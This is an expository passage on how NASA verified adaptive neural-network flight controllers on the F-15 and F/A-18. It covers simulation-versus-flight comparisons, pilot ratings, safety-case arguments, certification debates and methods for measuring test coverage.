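A hardover test on a computer model is useful only if the aircraft carries the same controller. As described earlier, the team ran one check case in the Simulink model, in the generated C code and on the flight hardware. Comparing the outputs in that order helps locate an error. If the model's output differs from the C code's, the fault probably lies in the translation. If those two match but the hardware's output differs, engineers can check the data links, the timing or the hand-written code that connects the network to the aircraft.

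The tolerance for the hardware comparison is harder to choose. The 16-bit data bus allows 65,536 values, so a signal that ranges from −300 to 300 moves in steps of about 0.009. A difference of that size is harmless in a single command, but in a network that learns, small differences also enter the weights and can build up. A tolerance that works for the first second may therefore be too tight after several minutes, and a looser one could hide a real fault.

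The X-43A shows how easily a team can explain away a mismatch between simulations. In the difficult test cases for the first aircraft, the hardware simulation agreed with the all-software version for about 100 seconds after separation from the rocket, then drifted. Redifer and colleagues report that the team attributed the drift to time delays and slightly different starting conditions, and accepted it because it came after the main engine experiment. The drift appeared again with the second aircraft. While testing the third, the team found the cause. The simulation was meant to switch aerodynamic data when the engine door reached exactly zero degrees, but the calibrated position never equalled zero. After the team fixed this, the two versions agreed very well.

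The error existed only in the test equipment, so it had not endangered the first two aircraft. But the same explanation could have led engineers to overlook an error in the flight software. Engineers can more safely accept a mismatch that seems harmless after they have deliberately reproduced it and shown that the suspected cause accounts for its size.

### What happened to failed tests

For the formal Gen 2a tests, the team wrote numbered requirements, each stating something the system "shall" do. Each requirement had its own test procedure, with scripted inputs and recorded outputs. The person running the test and a witness both judged the result a pass or a fail. This makes each requirement traceable to its evidence, and the scripted inputs make a failed test easy to repeat.

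The team wrote a discrepancy report for every failure and classified it as a required fix, a minor limitation or a problem that a procedure could work around. Testing continued after each failure because none of the faults was serious enough to require a new flight program. Continuing lets a team see all the known faults together before deciding what to fix, but a later correction can invalidate results already collected.

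That risk applied to the hardover tests. The limiter's settings were in configuration files, like those the team changed to correct faults after formal testing. The flight computer checked that a file had arrived intact, but that check cannot show that the values in the file are safe. Any change to the limiter, the network gains or the weight limits would justify repeating at least the worst hardover cases.

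Larson and colleagues report that fixing other discrepancies would have required a new flight program. The team considered them minor, left them open and worked around them. Bomben and colleagues describe a similar decision for Gen 2. Pilots found that the cockpit controls did not fully match the specification, and the project chose not to spend its limited resources correcting them.

Leaving a known fault unfixed can be safer than changing the software, since the change may introduce new errors and needs its own testing. But a workaround depends on people remembering it. Engaging the Gen 2 network with a failure selected could take 14 switch and button actions, and the control room had to approve and confirm each selection. That was workable for trained crews on a planned test flight. A pilot whose aircraft had just been damaged would not have enough time or a control room to help, so a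 fault that was minor in the experiment might matter more in service.

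## Comparing the simulation with flight

Every simulated result so far, from the pilots' ratings to the hardover loads, is only as good as the simulator's model of the aircraft. Engineers can check that model against flight data in two ways. In a prediction, they run the simulator before the flight and see whether the aircraft behaves as forecast. In a replay, they record the pilot's stick, pedal and throttle movements in flight, feed them into the simulator and compare the simulated motion with the aircraft's actual motion.

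### Why a replay is weaker evidence

A replay does not test the hardest part of the forecast, which is predicting what the pilot will do. The simulator receives the pilot's recorded corrections at the moments they were made in flight, even if its own motion did not require them. A replay therefore can't show whether the simulator would have led a pilot into an oscillation. Engineers also have the flight data before they start, so they can adjust the model until its curves match the recorded ones.

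The controller can hide errors too, because it pushes both the real and the simulated aircraft towards the same reference motion. Take a simple pitch controller:

dq/dt = −a q + b u

u = k (r − q)

Here q is the pitch rate, r the desired rate, u the surface command, a the natural damping, b the strength of the surface and k the controller's gain. The pitch rate settles at

q = r × bk / (a + bk)

Let a = 1 and k = 9. Suppose the simulator uses b = 1, but the real surface is 20 percent weaker, so b = 0.8.

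| | Simulator | Aircraft | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch rate q | 0.900 r | 0.878 r | 2.4% |
| Surface command u | 0.900 r | 1.098 r | 22% |

The pitch-rate curves from simulation and flight would almost coincide, but the error would show in the surface command. A useful replay therefore compares the surface positions and the network's output as well as the aircraft's motion.

Replaying a pilot's recorded stick movements removes differences in how pilots fly, so any mismatch must come from the model, the starting conditions or the weather. A late mismatch is not always serious, because if the aircraft is nearly unstable, a tiny initial difference grows and the recorded stick movements cannot correct for it.

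### Formation flying with a frozen stabilator

In the 2006 F-15 flights, two pilots flew in formation with each of the three stabilator locks, about two aircraft widths from an F-18. They moved out of position and returned with increasing aggressiveness. For desired performance, they had to keep a wingtip missile launcher lined up with a small area around the F-18's cockpit 75 percent of the time.

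Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, compared the aircraft's responses in flight with those of a linear model that they had checked against the full nonlinear simulation. They measured the aircraft's responses while a pilot moved the stick back and forth increasingly fast, with the neural network off.

| Response | Agreement between model and flight |
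|---|---|
| Pitching caused by pitch stick | Good |
| Rolling caused by roll stick | Fairly good |
| Rolling caused by pitch stick | Good |
| Pitching caused by roll stick | Weaker, especially in slow movements |

The model correctly predicted the aircraft's strange handling with the stabilator frozen, when moving the stick in pitch produced more roll rate than pitch rate. It matched flight least well in one of the two cross-coupled responses. Engineers had the least guidance there because, as Bomben and colleagues point out, the aerospace standards for building simulation models did not cover coupling between pitch and roll surfaces.

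The forecast of the pilots' difficulty was much less accurate than the forecast of the motion. The team had expected the frozen stabilator to degrade handling badly, leaving the network much to improve. Pilot A's first attempt, with the surface frozen at trim, seemed to confirm this. The pilot rated regaining position 6 and holding it 5. A fault in a flight control channel ended that flight before the pilot could try the network. When pilot A repeated the test on a later flight, both ratings were 3.

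The table gives the Cooper-Harper ratings for holding position, and ratings for pilot-induced oscillation (PIO) on a separate scale from 1 (no tendency) to 6. Pilot B rated pitch and roll separately when the network was on.

| Stabilator | Pilot | Holding position, network off | Holding position, network on | PIO, network off | PIO, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At trim | A | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4, later 3 | 4, improving to 3 |
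| At trim | B | 4 | 4 pitch, 7 roll | 4 | 2 pitch, 4 roll |
| −2° | A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| −2° | B | 3 | 4 pitch, 7 roll | 2 | 2 pitch, 5 roll |
| −4° | A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| −4° | B | 3 | 4 pitch, 4 roll | 2 | 2 pitch, 2 roll |

Both pilots rated the healthy aircraft 2 for holding position. With the failure, they learned, apparently without noticing, to compensate by moving the stick diagonally, so that a roll input cancelled the unwanted roll from each pitch input. This left the network little to improve. It may also have changed what the network learned, because diagonal inputs make pitch and roll errors occur together.

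The network did help in pitch. In pilot A's flight with the −2 degree lock, the frequency at which the aircraft responded most strongly rose from about 2.1 to nearly 3 radians per second, and the pilot described the aircraft as less sluggish. Unwanted rolling near that frequency fell by about 30 percent.

### Why the network caused a roll oscillation

Pilot B gave two ratings of 7 because of a side-to-side oscillation that the pilot had not encountered with the network off. To find the cause, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the weights recorded at the end of each flight into the linear model and held them constant. In the two cases rated 7, unlike the others, the roll response dropped sharply at stick movements faster than 4 to 5 radians per second, which does not happen in a normal aircraft.

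They traced this mainly to one weight in the pitch network, which fed roll signals into the pitch command. The weight also reduced the pitching caused by roll stick. When they set it to zero in the model, the roll response looked normal again but the unwanted pitching returned. A weight in the roll network could have offset the harm, and raising its size from 0.15 to its limit of 0.50 restored the roll response with no apparent drawback.

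The roll network never made that change because its dead zone blocked the error signal. The team had sized the dead zone from simulated flights of a healthy aircraft, and the roll errors stayed inside it even during the oscillation. The simulator could predict the aircraft's motion fairly well, but the team still chose a poor setting because the simulated manoeuvres did not resemble the ones that mattered.

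This analysis explained the oscillation only after the flight, and it does not show that anyone could have forecast it. The model required the final weights from the flight, which depended on how each pilot had flown. The direct comparisons in the table of responses were all made with the network off, so they validate the model of the damaged aircraft much better than they validate any forecast of how the network would learn.

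In a second task, the network made a different axis worse. Bomben and colleagues had the pilots hold a gun sight on an F-18 in a 3 g turn. With the stabilator frozen at trim, switching on the network worsened pilot B's PIO rating in pitch from 2 to 5 and improved it in roll from 2 to 1. In formation, the same pilot had found the PIO tendency in pitch better with the network on. The team could have learned little about problems in one task from even a perfect simulation of the other.

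### Predicting handling from simulated motion

Bomben's group also compared numerical measures of handling, again with the stabilator frozen at trim and the network off. They fitted simple formulas to data from stick sweeps in one flight and three simulator runs, two flown by the project pilots and one with an automated input.

| Measure | Flight | Simulator, pilot A | Simulator, pilot B | Simulator, automated |
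|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch natural frequency (rad/s) | 2.11 | 1.96 | 2.12 | 1.96 |
| Pitch damping | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Roll time constant (s) | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Predicted Cooper-Harper rating | 8.4 | 7.7 | 6.5 | 7.4 |

The frequency and the roll time constant agree closely, but the simulations overestimated the damping, which is the dangerous direction for an error. In a simple second-order system, the flight estimate of 0.43 gives an overshoot of about 22 percent after a sudden command, compared with 15 or 16 percent for the piloted simulator values and 4 percent for the automated one. A team that relied on the automated run would have expected a much steadier aircraft. The flight estimate is less certain than the others because a linear relation between stick and motion fitted the flight data less well.

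The last row comes from a formula that converts motion into a pilot rating. Applied to the flight data, it predicted a rating of 8.4, but the pilots' actual ratings for this failure were between 3 and 6. The simulator cannot have caused most of that gap, because even a perfect simulator would have led to the same wrong prediction. The formula did not account for pilots' ability to learn to fly the damaged aircraft.

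### Removing pitch stability with the canards

The canard failures produced the clearest difference between simulation and flight. Bomben and colleagues found that, with a multiplier of −0.5 and the network off, the aircraft's pitch response changed less than the simulator had predicted. Turning the network on brought the response closer to the reference model, but there was less to correct because the failure was milder than predicted.

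With the network, pilot A's ratings in formation improved from 2.5 to 2 for regaining position and from 3 to 2 for holding it, and the PIO rating fell from 4 to 1. Pilot B's rating improved from 4 to 2 for holding position but worsened from 3 to 4 for regaining it. In the 3 g turn, pilot B found pitch slightly better with the network and roll slightly worse, although the canard failure acts mainly in pitch.

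When the simulator exaggerates the effects of damage, the crew is safe because the real aircraft is easier to fly than the one they trained on. But the experiment is less useful because the network passes an easier test than the team intended. There is also no reason to expect the simulator to exaggerate the next kind of damage.

The team then added more severe multipliers, and Bosworth reports flights down to −1.75 without adaptation and −1.5 with it. Before each measurement with the network on, the pilot flew a fixed series of stick raps, doublets, rolls and turns, which also trained the network. The table shows how far the strength of the pitch control loop could fall before the aircraft became unstable (converted from decibels) and the loop's phase margin, which is its tolerance for extra lag.

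| Canard multiplier | Allowable loss of gain, network off | Allowable loss of gain, network on | Phase margin, network off | Phase margin, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 28° | 41° |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% | 17° | 46° |
| −1.75 | 7% | not flown | 12° | not flown |

The best flight evidence for the Gen 2 network is that the aircraft's margins stayed roughly level with the network on as the multiplier grew more negative, whereas the aircraft came close to instability without it.

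Bosworth could not measure the margins directly, because the aircraft could not inject a programmed sweep at the control surfaces. Bosworth instead calculated them by combining the aircraft's measured response with a mathematical model of the controller, using the average of each weight over the sweep. This is a modest weakness, since the method gave an excellent match when checked against a directly measured response. A larger weakness is that the pilots had not yet flown the formation and tracking tasks with these multipliers, and the frozen-stabilator flights had already shown that a better response on paper can come with a worse pilot rating.

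### From Gen 2 to Gen 2a

To help explain the redesign, Burken and colleagues replayed signals recorded during a Gen 2 formation flight through the dead zone of the new controller, Gen 2a. This dead zone ignored roll-rate errors below 2 degrees per second. In the flight, the first input of Gen 2's roll network had received almost nothing after the first few seconds of the failure. With the new dead zone, the same signals would have kept it learning.

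The replay shows that the information existed, but not that Gen 2a would have prevented the oscillation. The recorded motion came from an aircraft under Gen 2's control. If Gen 2a had been flying, it would have issued different commands, the aircraft would have moved differently, and the pilot would have reacted to that different motion.

The team settled the question with flight tests. With the left stabilator frozen at trim, pilots rolled the aircraft from one bank angle to another, mostly at Mach 0.7 and 20,000 feet.

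| Controller | Largest roll-rate error | Average rating for holding formation |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | about 14°/s | 4 |
| Gen 2 | about the same or worse | 5 |
| Gen 2a | 7°/s | 3 |

The halved error is good evidence that the redesign worked for this failure. Because no pilot can repeat a manoeuvre exactly, Burken's group also compared the average and the spread of the errors, and Gen 2a did best on these as well.

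The ratings are weaker evidence. The Gen 2 average of 5 matches the mean of pilot A's 3 and pilot B's roll rating of 7 from the earlier flights. With pilot B's pitch rating of 4 instead, the average would be 3.5, which is better than no adaptation. Burken's group acknowledges that a definitive comparison would need more ratings. The redesign also changed several things at once, so we cannot tell from the flights which change mattered most.

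### The Gen 2a replay

Larson and colleagues published the most direct comparison of the adapting controller in simulation and in flight. In flight at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet, the software froze the left stabilator at trim 7.5 seconds into a manoeuvre. The team then ran the simulator with the recorded stick, pedal and throttle inputs and plotted eight quantities from both the flight and the simulation: angle of attack, bank angle, the three rates of rotation and the outputs of the three networks.

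Larson's group judged that the curves matched very well, with the possible exception of the yaw network's output. They noted that this signal was very small and that yaw is hard to match even in a healthy aircraft.

That explanation is reasonable for this manoeuvre, since a large percentage error in a tiny command hardly moves the aircraft. But the yaw network was also the one whose weights kept growing in the earlier simulator test of a healthy aircraft. If its output drifts over several minutes, a small initial mismatch could become large. The team could have tested this by replaying a much longer flight and comparing the individual weights. Comparing weights would reveal differences that cancel out in the network's total output.

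This replay is stronger than a comparison of motion alone because it includes the network outputs. But it covers only one failure in one flight condition, and the team judged the match by eye, without setting a numerical tolerance beforehand. To set one, they would have had to decide how large a yaw mismatch was acceptable before seeing one.

### A simpler adaptive law on the F/A-18

NASA next tested a much simpler adaptive controller on an F/A-18 to find out whether a simple adaptive law could pass ordinary flight qualification and still be useful. Pavlock and colleagues report ten research flights by five pilots, completed in January 2011.

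Gen 2 had 23 weights, whereas the simplest F/A-18 version in effect had one adjustable number for pitch and one for roll. Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, in *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, give the law. With its constants combined into one, the roll part is

correction = θ p

dθ/dt = Γ e p

where p is the roll rate, e the desired roll rate minus the measured one, and Γ the learning rate. If the damaged aircraft rolls too fast to the right, p is positive and e negative, so θ falls and the correction opposes the roll. In effect, θ replaces lost damping.

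In the piloted simulator, this law sometimes adapted too far and made the aircraft unstable, so the team built a second version that learned more slowly during large motions and restrained θ. A third version added another adjustable number to each axis, which could cancel disturbances not proportional to the aircraft's rotation.

Before testing these adaptive versions, the team flew the non-adaptive controller on which the versions were built. Miller, in *Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion Baseline Control Law*, found that the flight results agreed well with the simulator's predictions. This gave the adaptive tests a sound starting point, but the comparison covered only the non-adaptive controller.

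In *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity*, Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues describe two failures that mixed pitch and roll. In one, software added part of the roll stick input to the pitch command. They chose this direction because a study at the US Air Force Test Pilot School had found that pitching caused by roll harms handling three times as much as the reverse. The F-15 model had also predicted this response least well. For precise tracking, the most complex version of the adaptive controller earned the same ratings with the failure as the ordinary controller did without it.

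The other failure froze the left stabilator slightly off trim, as on the F-15. All three versions greatly reduced the roll error, but the two pilots' ratings did not consistently improve, and one pilot rated every controller the same. If a batch run had scored only tracking error, the result would have looked like a clear success.

Hanson's group tested two failures, an 80 percent loss of pitch damping and a 117 percent loss of roll damping. The second reversed the sign of the roll damping, so rolling motion tended to grow. All three versions improved the ratings for regaining position after either failure. With the healthy aircraft, however, the most complex version worsened one pilot's rating for that part of the task to 5, because its extra number kept changing during abrupt pitch inputs.

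The most serious surprise occurred when a pilot flew close behind a lead aircraft with the roll damping failure and the second adaptive version active. The lead aircraft's wingtip vortex pushed steadily on one wing, which kept a positive bias in the roll error. Every time the aircraft rolled in the positive direction, the product of e and p pushed θ upwards. θ started at exactly the value needed to cancel the failure. One period of positive roll rate drove it to zero, which brought the failure back, and another about two seconds later drove it to the same size with the opposite sign, which doubled the failure. A severe roll oscillation followed.

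A simulator without the lead aircraft's wake could not produce this sequence, however accurate its model of the F/A-18. The pilot repeated the task, and the published rating comes from the second attempt. Hanson's group suspects the pilot may have flown it more gently after the oscillation, so the rating probably overstates how well the controller performed.

Pavlock's group found a simpler gap in their simulator sessions, which had concentrated on the test manoeuvres and often left out the flying needed to set them up. In flight, small unwanted pitch movements appeared while pilots were getting into position for the air-to-air task. The team could have looked for these beforehand with little extra effort by simulating the whole flight.

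Williams-Hayes later credited the F/A-18 design with improvements similar to those of the F-15 system at much lower complexity. This is encouraging for testers of such controllers, but it is not a direct comparison of the two designs because the aircraft, pilots and most of the failures were different.

### How far a match extends

These flights justify some trust in the F-15 simulator near Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet, for a frozen left stabilator and moderate manoeuvres. Even there, the trust should depend on the size of the control input. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that after the aircraft rebalanced, the three stabilator positions gave almost the same response to small inputs. In a full-stick roll, however, a larger offset makes the surfaces more likely to run out of travel because they start closer to their limits, and agreement in formation flying hardly tests that part of the simulation.

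The flights provide very little evidence about a stabilator that has torn away. The surface was always attached, with air flowing over it, so no flight measured the loss of natural stability (A_L in the earlier equations) or the resulting imbalance. Engineers can estimate part of A_L from the stabilator's control effect, b_L, because tilting the tail and changing the angle of the oncoming air have related effects. But the estimate leaves out the disturbed airflow around a broken stump, the lost weight and any damage to nearby structure.

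The F/A-18 damping failures leave a similar gap. The team created them by altering the aerodynamic tables inside the controller, so the airframe was undamaged. The flights tested the adaptive law with real pilots, sensors and turbulence, but they did not test whether anyone can predict the aerodynamics of real damage.

Combined failures are also untested. Even if the simulator represents a frozen stabilator and a canard failure correctly one at a time, the network would learn from both sets of errors at once, and a weight that helps with one could hurt with the other. This happened even with a single failure, when the weight that reduced unwanted pitching worsened the roll response. Predicting the effects of a combined failure, with a tolerance fixed in advance and a pilot who had not practised it, would test the simulator much more severely than another replay of a surface locked at trim.

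## Judging whether the testing was enough

How much testing is enough depends on the decision the testing has to support. Before the F-15 flew with a learning network, NASA had to decide whether trained test pilots could fly it safely in a few planned conditions. An authority that certifies airliners would have to decide whether ordinary crews could rely on a learning controller after unexpected damage.

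### The argument for flying the F-15

Engineers can set out the reasons for such a decision in a safety case. Rushby's *Safety Cases for Adaptive Systems* describes this as explicit claims, evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two and make the assumptions clear. Independent assessors then evaluate the safety case.

Larson and colleagues describe most of the pieces of a safety case for Gen 2a but do not assemble them into one argument, so the table does. A step counts as stated if the project's engineers claimed it in their papers, and as inferred if the argument depends on it but they left it implicit.

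| Step | Support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft will meet only failures from a short list | Software creates each failure, and the pilot can switch it off | Stated |
| The network will act only within set flight limits | The flight computer disconnects it outside them | Stated |
| If the network misbehaves, the conventional control laws will take over in time | Hardover runs, disconnection tests and the 80 percent load rule | Stated |
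| The conventional control laws will then fly the aircraft safely | The regular four-channel flight computer, with the simulated failure removed | Inferred |
| The software meets its numbered requirements | Scripted tests that two people judged, with workarounds for minor faults | Stated |
| The pilot and control room will catch slower problems | Live displays of limits, failures and weights | Displays stated, timely reaction inferred |
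| The remaining risk is low enough to fly | All the steps above | Inferred |

The argument relies mostly on the takeover step, which does not require the network to learn well. The network sends only three corrections to the flight computer, one each for roll, pitch and yaw, and the team could inject false values without knowing which weights might produce them. Testing the worst commands is a far smaller task than testing everything the network might learn.

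Larson and colleagues conclude that any problem with the network would return the aircraft to its conventional control laws. Where they describe the monitors, they say more cautiously that the monitors would do this "for most failures". The cautious version fits the evidence better, because the side-to-side oscillation in the Gen 2 flights grew out of ordinary learning, without a hardover.

The control room was there partly to catch these slower problems. Its screens marked any exceeded flight limit in red until the pilot reset a cockpit switch. Another page plotted the weights for each axis, and engineers could scroll back to an event they had missed. Warnings flashed for serious faults and for screens that had stopped receiving data. The floating limiter had to stop a pitch hardover within about a tenth of a second, too soon for the control room to help, but a weight that grew for several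 minutes would leave time for an engineer to notice it and call the pilot.

### Why the argument does not extend to passenger service

The F-15 didn't need its neural network to fly safely, because if the network disconnected, the simulated failure ended too, and the pilot had a healthy aircraft with familiar controls. An airline would install a neural controller to handle damage that the ordinary controller handles badly. Disconnecting it would leave the crew with the same damage and less help, so disconnection, which most of the research argument relies on, might fail when it was needed.

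The other steps are also weaker when the damage is real. Real damage is not chosen from a preset list, the crew cannot stay above 15,000 feet because they have to land, and they have no engineers monitoring the network's weights.

Jacklin similarly distinguishes research testing from certification. Research teams restrict the operating conditions, the hardware and the kinds of adaptation so that they can demonstrate an idea in a reasonable time. This leaves someone else to develop a certifiable controller.

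How much testing is enough also depends on how much the controller will fly. Suppose it has a one in 1,000 chance of a dangerous malfunction on each flight. A research programme of 30 flights would have about a 3 percent chance of at least one malfunction, with a test pilot and several safeguards ready. An airline fleet making ten million flights a year would have about 10,000 malfunctions a year. The F-15 programme was closer to the 30-flight example. Bosworth (2009), in *Integrated Resilient Aircraft Control Project Full Scale Flight Validation*, dates Gen 2 to 2006, the improved versions to 2008 and the aircraft's last flight to 30 January 2009.

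When a team cannot show that an adaptive controller is reliable in every condition, Jacklin says the team can either narrow what the controller has to do, which makes the tests more specific, or add software that checks the controller's health in flight. The F-15 team did both. Jacklin also suggests that a controller the pilot switches on might qualify for a lower safety category as a pilot's aid, and gives the example of an autopilot with a wings-level button, which can recover an aircraft from 75 degrees of bank and 50 degrees of pitch.

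A button that turns the network on would keep a faulty network from affecting undamaged aircraft, which account for nearly all flights. It would protect a damaged aircraft less, because the crew would press it when a fault in the network could do the most harm.

### Jacklin's test matrix and the missing standard

For certification, Jacklin wants a table of all the planned tests, called a test matrix. It should come with an explanation of why the engineers chose each test and how the tests together give adequate coverage. Each test also needs stated conditions, step-by-step instructions and criteria for passing. Under DO-178B, developers are supposed to write the tests before the code. Jacklin accepts that a research team cannot do this, because it is still finding out what the controller should do.

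The F-15 failure menu only partly meets this demand. The menu stops at 4 degrees because releasing a larger lock causes a jolt, but this does not show that the smaller locks are enough. Larson and colleagues do not explain why steps of 2 degrees between locks should suffice, or why a result at one speed should hold at another.

DO-178B contains no measure for deciding whether a test plan is adequate, so even a complete matrix would not have settled the question in 2008. That decision falls to the FAA and a designated engineering representative, an engineer who works out the certification process with the agency. For an ordinary controller, they can look at earlier approved projects, but no adaptive controller of this kind had yet received approval for civilian use.

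Jacklin (2006) writes in the slides *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that testing relies entirely on the engineer to identify the scenarios, and that adequate coverage is "hard to prove". Simulation also costs more as it becomes more realistic, so a team may reject a useful software change because it cannot afford to retest it.

Some developers thought the existing methods were sufficient. Jacklin associates this view with Santhanam, a Boeing software specialist who spoke at a NASA and FAA conference in 2005. On this view, an adaptive controller can satisfy every DO-178B guideline with the methods already used for other software. Jacklin and colleagues also credit Santhanam with pointing out that adaptive software behaves repeatably, as the Gen 2 learning law does.

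The two sides disagree less than it may seem. Jacklin sorted the standard's guidance into 25 topics and judged only six to be harder for adaptive software, including the performance requirements, the verification plan and the test cases. Jacklin also accepts that developers can write all the required documents. The difficulty is knowing whether the tests in those documents are good enough.

Rushby describes DO-178B as "about correctness, not safety". Developers have to show that the code matches its specification, and ordinary certification also requires a separate argument that the specified control method is safe. Rushby explains in *Certification for Adaptive Controls* that engineers design an ordinary controller for a model of the aircraft, then use gain and phase margins to allow for differences between the model and the real aircraft, such as dents, dirt, weight and actuator performance.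 Flight tests check the result.

Santhanam's view is persuasive for the software, because the Gen 2 learning law is a short formula and programmers can use familiar methods to show that their code implements it. The margins are harder to carry over, because a missing stabilator is a much larger change than a dent.

Repeatable behaviour lets engineers rerun a failed test, but it does not show that the testing was enough, because they still have to choose the starting states. Jacklin and colleagues note that a controller may restart in flight after a reboot, or when the pilot turns on adaptation, so its starting state will vary.

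### Does adding methods add confidence?

Testers can use several methods in the hope that each catches what the others miss. Jacklin and colleagues expect certification to need a combination of analysis, tools and simulation. They also repeat a warning that Heimdahl made about N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a version of the same program. Nobody knows how much more confidence several tools provide than one.

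A calculation shows why. Suppose two methods each miss 10 percent of serious faults. The share that both miss is

m² + ρ m(1 − m)

where m is 0.1 and ρ is the correlation between their misses.

| Correlation between misses | Faults that both methods miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% |
| 1 (the same faults) | 10% |

The second method might therefore reduce the missed faults tenfold or not at all. To find out, the team would need to measure the correlation between the two methods' misses, for example by planting faults and recording which ones each method misses.

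Larson and colleagues report that the F-15 team did all the formal testing of the network software with the Dryden simulation. This was an important weakness, because one error in the aerodynamic model could distort the results of scripted runs, piloted sessions and fault injection alike. Flight tests provided more independent evidence, though they covered far fewer conditions.

A safety case would make such shared assumptions easier to see. Jacklin mentions that the European nuclear industry and Australian offshore oil operators have used safety cases, but doubts that following every good practice proves that a system is safe. Jacklin adds that a system that meets the spirit of DO-178B might also be unsafe.

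### Six kinds of coverage

The earlier sections described six ways to decide what simulation runs have covered. The last one in the table uses a surrogate, a statistical model such as the Gaussian process that predicted the Gen 2 simulator's runs.

| Kind of coverage | What engineers count | Claim it supports | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure list | Listed failures they have tested | The controller coped with these failures in the manoeuvres flown | Unlisted damage and other manoeuvres |
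| Grid | Combinations of chosen values | The controller passed at every grid point | Faults between points |
| Random sample | Independent runs without a failure | The failure rate is below a limit, at a stated confidence | Rarer faults, and conditions the sample underrepresents |
| Three-way | Combinations of bins for any three parameters | Every such combination occurred at least once | Faults that need more parameters or a small part of a bin |
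| Region margin | Distance from the expected values to the nearest failure found | The controller meets its requirements closer in, if the search found the true nearest failure | A nearer failure that the search missed |
| Surrogate uncertainty | Predicted result and its likely error at untested settings | Some predictions are more reliable than others | Sudden changes that the fitted runs did not reveal |

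These claims answer different questions, so a high score on one cannot stand in for another. An invented fault in a controller for a stuck left stabilator makes the differences concrete. Suppose the aircraft starts to oscillate only when three things happen together:

- The stabilator locks between 2.5 and 3.5 degrees from trim, out of a tested range of −4 to 4.
- The dynamic pressure is above 520 pounds per square foot, out of a range of 253 to 550.
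- The pilot starts a hard roll within one second of the failure, out of a range of 0 to 10 seconds.

These three conditions cover 1/8, 1/10 and 1/10 of their ranges, so the fault occupies 1/800 of the tested space.

The published failure list includes locks at 2 and 4 degrees but none between them, so the team could test every lock on the list, at every pressure and with every delay, and still miss the fault.

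An evenly spaced grid with five values per parameter uses the same five lock angles, so its 125 runs miss the fault too. Spacing the locks 1 degree apart gives nine angles and 225 runs. One of those runs combines a 3 degree lock with the highest pressure and an immediate roll, which exposes the fault.

Random testing does not depend on lucky spacing, but it takes many runs to find the fault reliably. If the computer draws all three values evenly from their ranges, the chance of hitting the fault is 14 percent with 125 runs, 71 percent with 1,000, and 98 percent with 2,995. These probabilities apply only to the chosen ranges. If real pilots nearly always roll hard within a second of a failure, the fault will be about ten times as common in service as in the sample.

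Three-way coverage does little better here with the same number of runs. With five bins per parameter, the dangerous conditions fall within one combination of bins but fill only 16 percent of it. One random run in each of the 125 combinations gives complete three-way coverage but only a 16 percent chance of finding the fault.

A region margin can be found by expanding a region outwards from the middle of each range, which serves as the expected value. The region first touches the fault at 80 percent of the full ranges. This is a useful warning because the controller fails in conditions it should handle. But if the aircraft behaves normally right up to the edge of the fault, a search has no gradient to guide it there and may report that the whole space is safe.

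Surrogates have a similar problem. Suppose runs at 2 and 4 degrees both pass, with the other two conditions at their dangerous values. In the Gaussian process described earlier, similarity between settings falls as exp(−r d²), where d is now the distance in degrees. If r is 0.1, the model's uncertainty at 3 degrees falls to 14 percent of its value before any runs. If r is 1, it falls only to 86 percent. The two passing runs cannot determine which value of r is right, so the model may assign a very high probability to a safe result at the angle where the aircraft oscillates.

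None of the six would reliably find the fault if it also depended on a weight the network had learned five minutes earlier, and every run started with the weights at zero.

### Covering what the network has learned

In 2016 the FAA published *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), which combines work by NASA's Langley Research Center and Honeywell. The study explains clearly why testing alone is inadequate for a controller that learns in flight, though it carries a disclaimer that it is not FAA policy.

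Their argument concerns the "learned state space", their term for the set of all values that learning could give the controller's adjustable numbers. These numbers vary continuously, so the set is infinite even if the designers limit each number's range, and testing cannot check every member. Testers also struggle to say what the correct output is, because it depends on what the controller has already learned.

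Wilkinson and colleagues identify two techniques that were still missing in 2016. One would divide the learned states into a manageable number of classes, so that a test of one state could represent its whole class. The other would measure how much of the learned state space the tests had covered, as structural coverage does for code.

If engineers split the range of each of the 23 weights in the Gen 2 networks into only two halves, they would have 2²³, or about 8.4 million, classes. One ten-second run in each would take more than two and a half years on a single computer at normal speed. Many of the combinations could never arise in flight, and two states in the same class could still behave differently. Three-way coverage with five bins per weight is more practical, with 221,375 combinations, but it cannot rule out a fault that involves four weights.

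The study proposes relying more on mathematical analysis and less on testing. Designers would first limit what the controller may learn, then prove that every state within the limits is safe. The simple delayed controller from the section on searching for failures illustrates the advantage. It is stable whenever its gain a and delay T satisfy aT < 1.571. If software keeps the gain at or below 12 per second and the delay never exceeds 0.1 seconds, then aT is at most 1.2, which proves the controller stable at every permitted fixed gain without any test runs.

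The proof applies only to a constant gain, but a learning controller keeps changing the gain. It also depends on the equation being accurate, and Jacklin objects that stability proofs need a known model of the aircraft, which may no longer hold after damage. Analysis can cover infinitely many learned states at once, but it has no advantage over simulation when both use the wrong aerodynamics.

Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They want monitors that detect when the assumptions behind a proof no longer hold, with a safe fallback and a smooth handover. They also list simulation and Monte Carlo runs among the methods that should supplement proof. They had not tried the whole approach on a real adaptive controller, some of the tools did not exist, and their table matching methods to the objectives of DO-178C was incomplete.

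Jacklin suggests a more modest way to check the learning itself. Engineers could give the algorithm an artificial aircraft model with one known solution, add sensor noise, and see whether it still finds that solution. This would give them a correct output to compare against, though only for the artificial aircraft.

### Situation coverage

Another approach is situation coverage, which Hawkins and Alexander (2019) define in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* as the proportion of all the situations a system could encounter that its tests include. A situation consists of a starting state and rules for how events may develop, so the vehicle's own actions can change what happens next.

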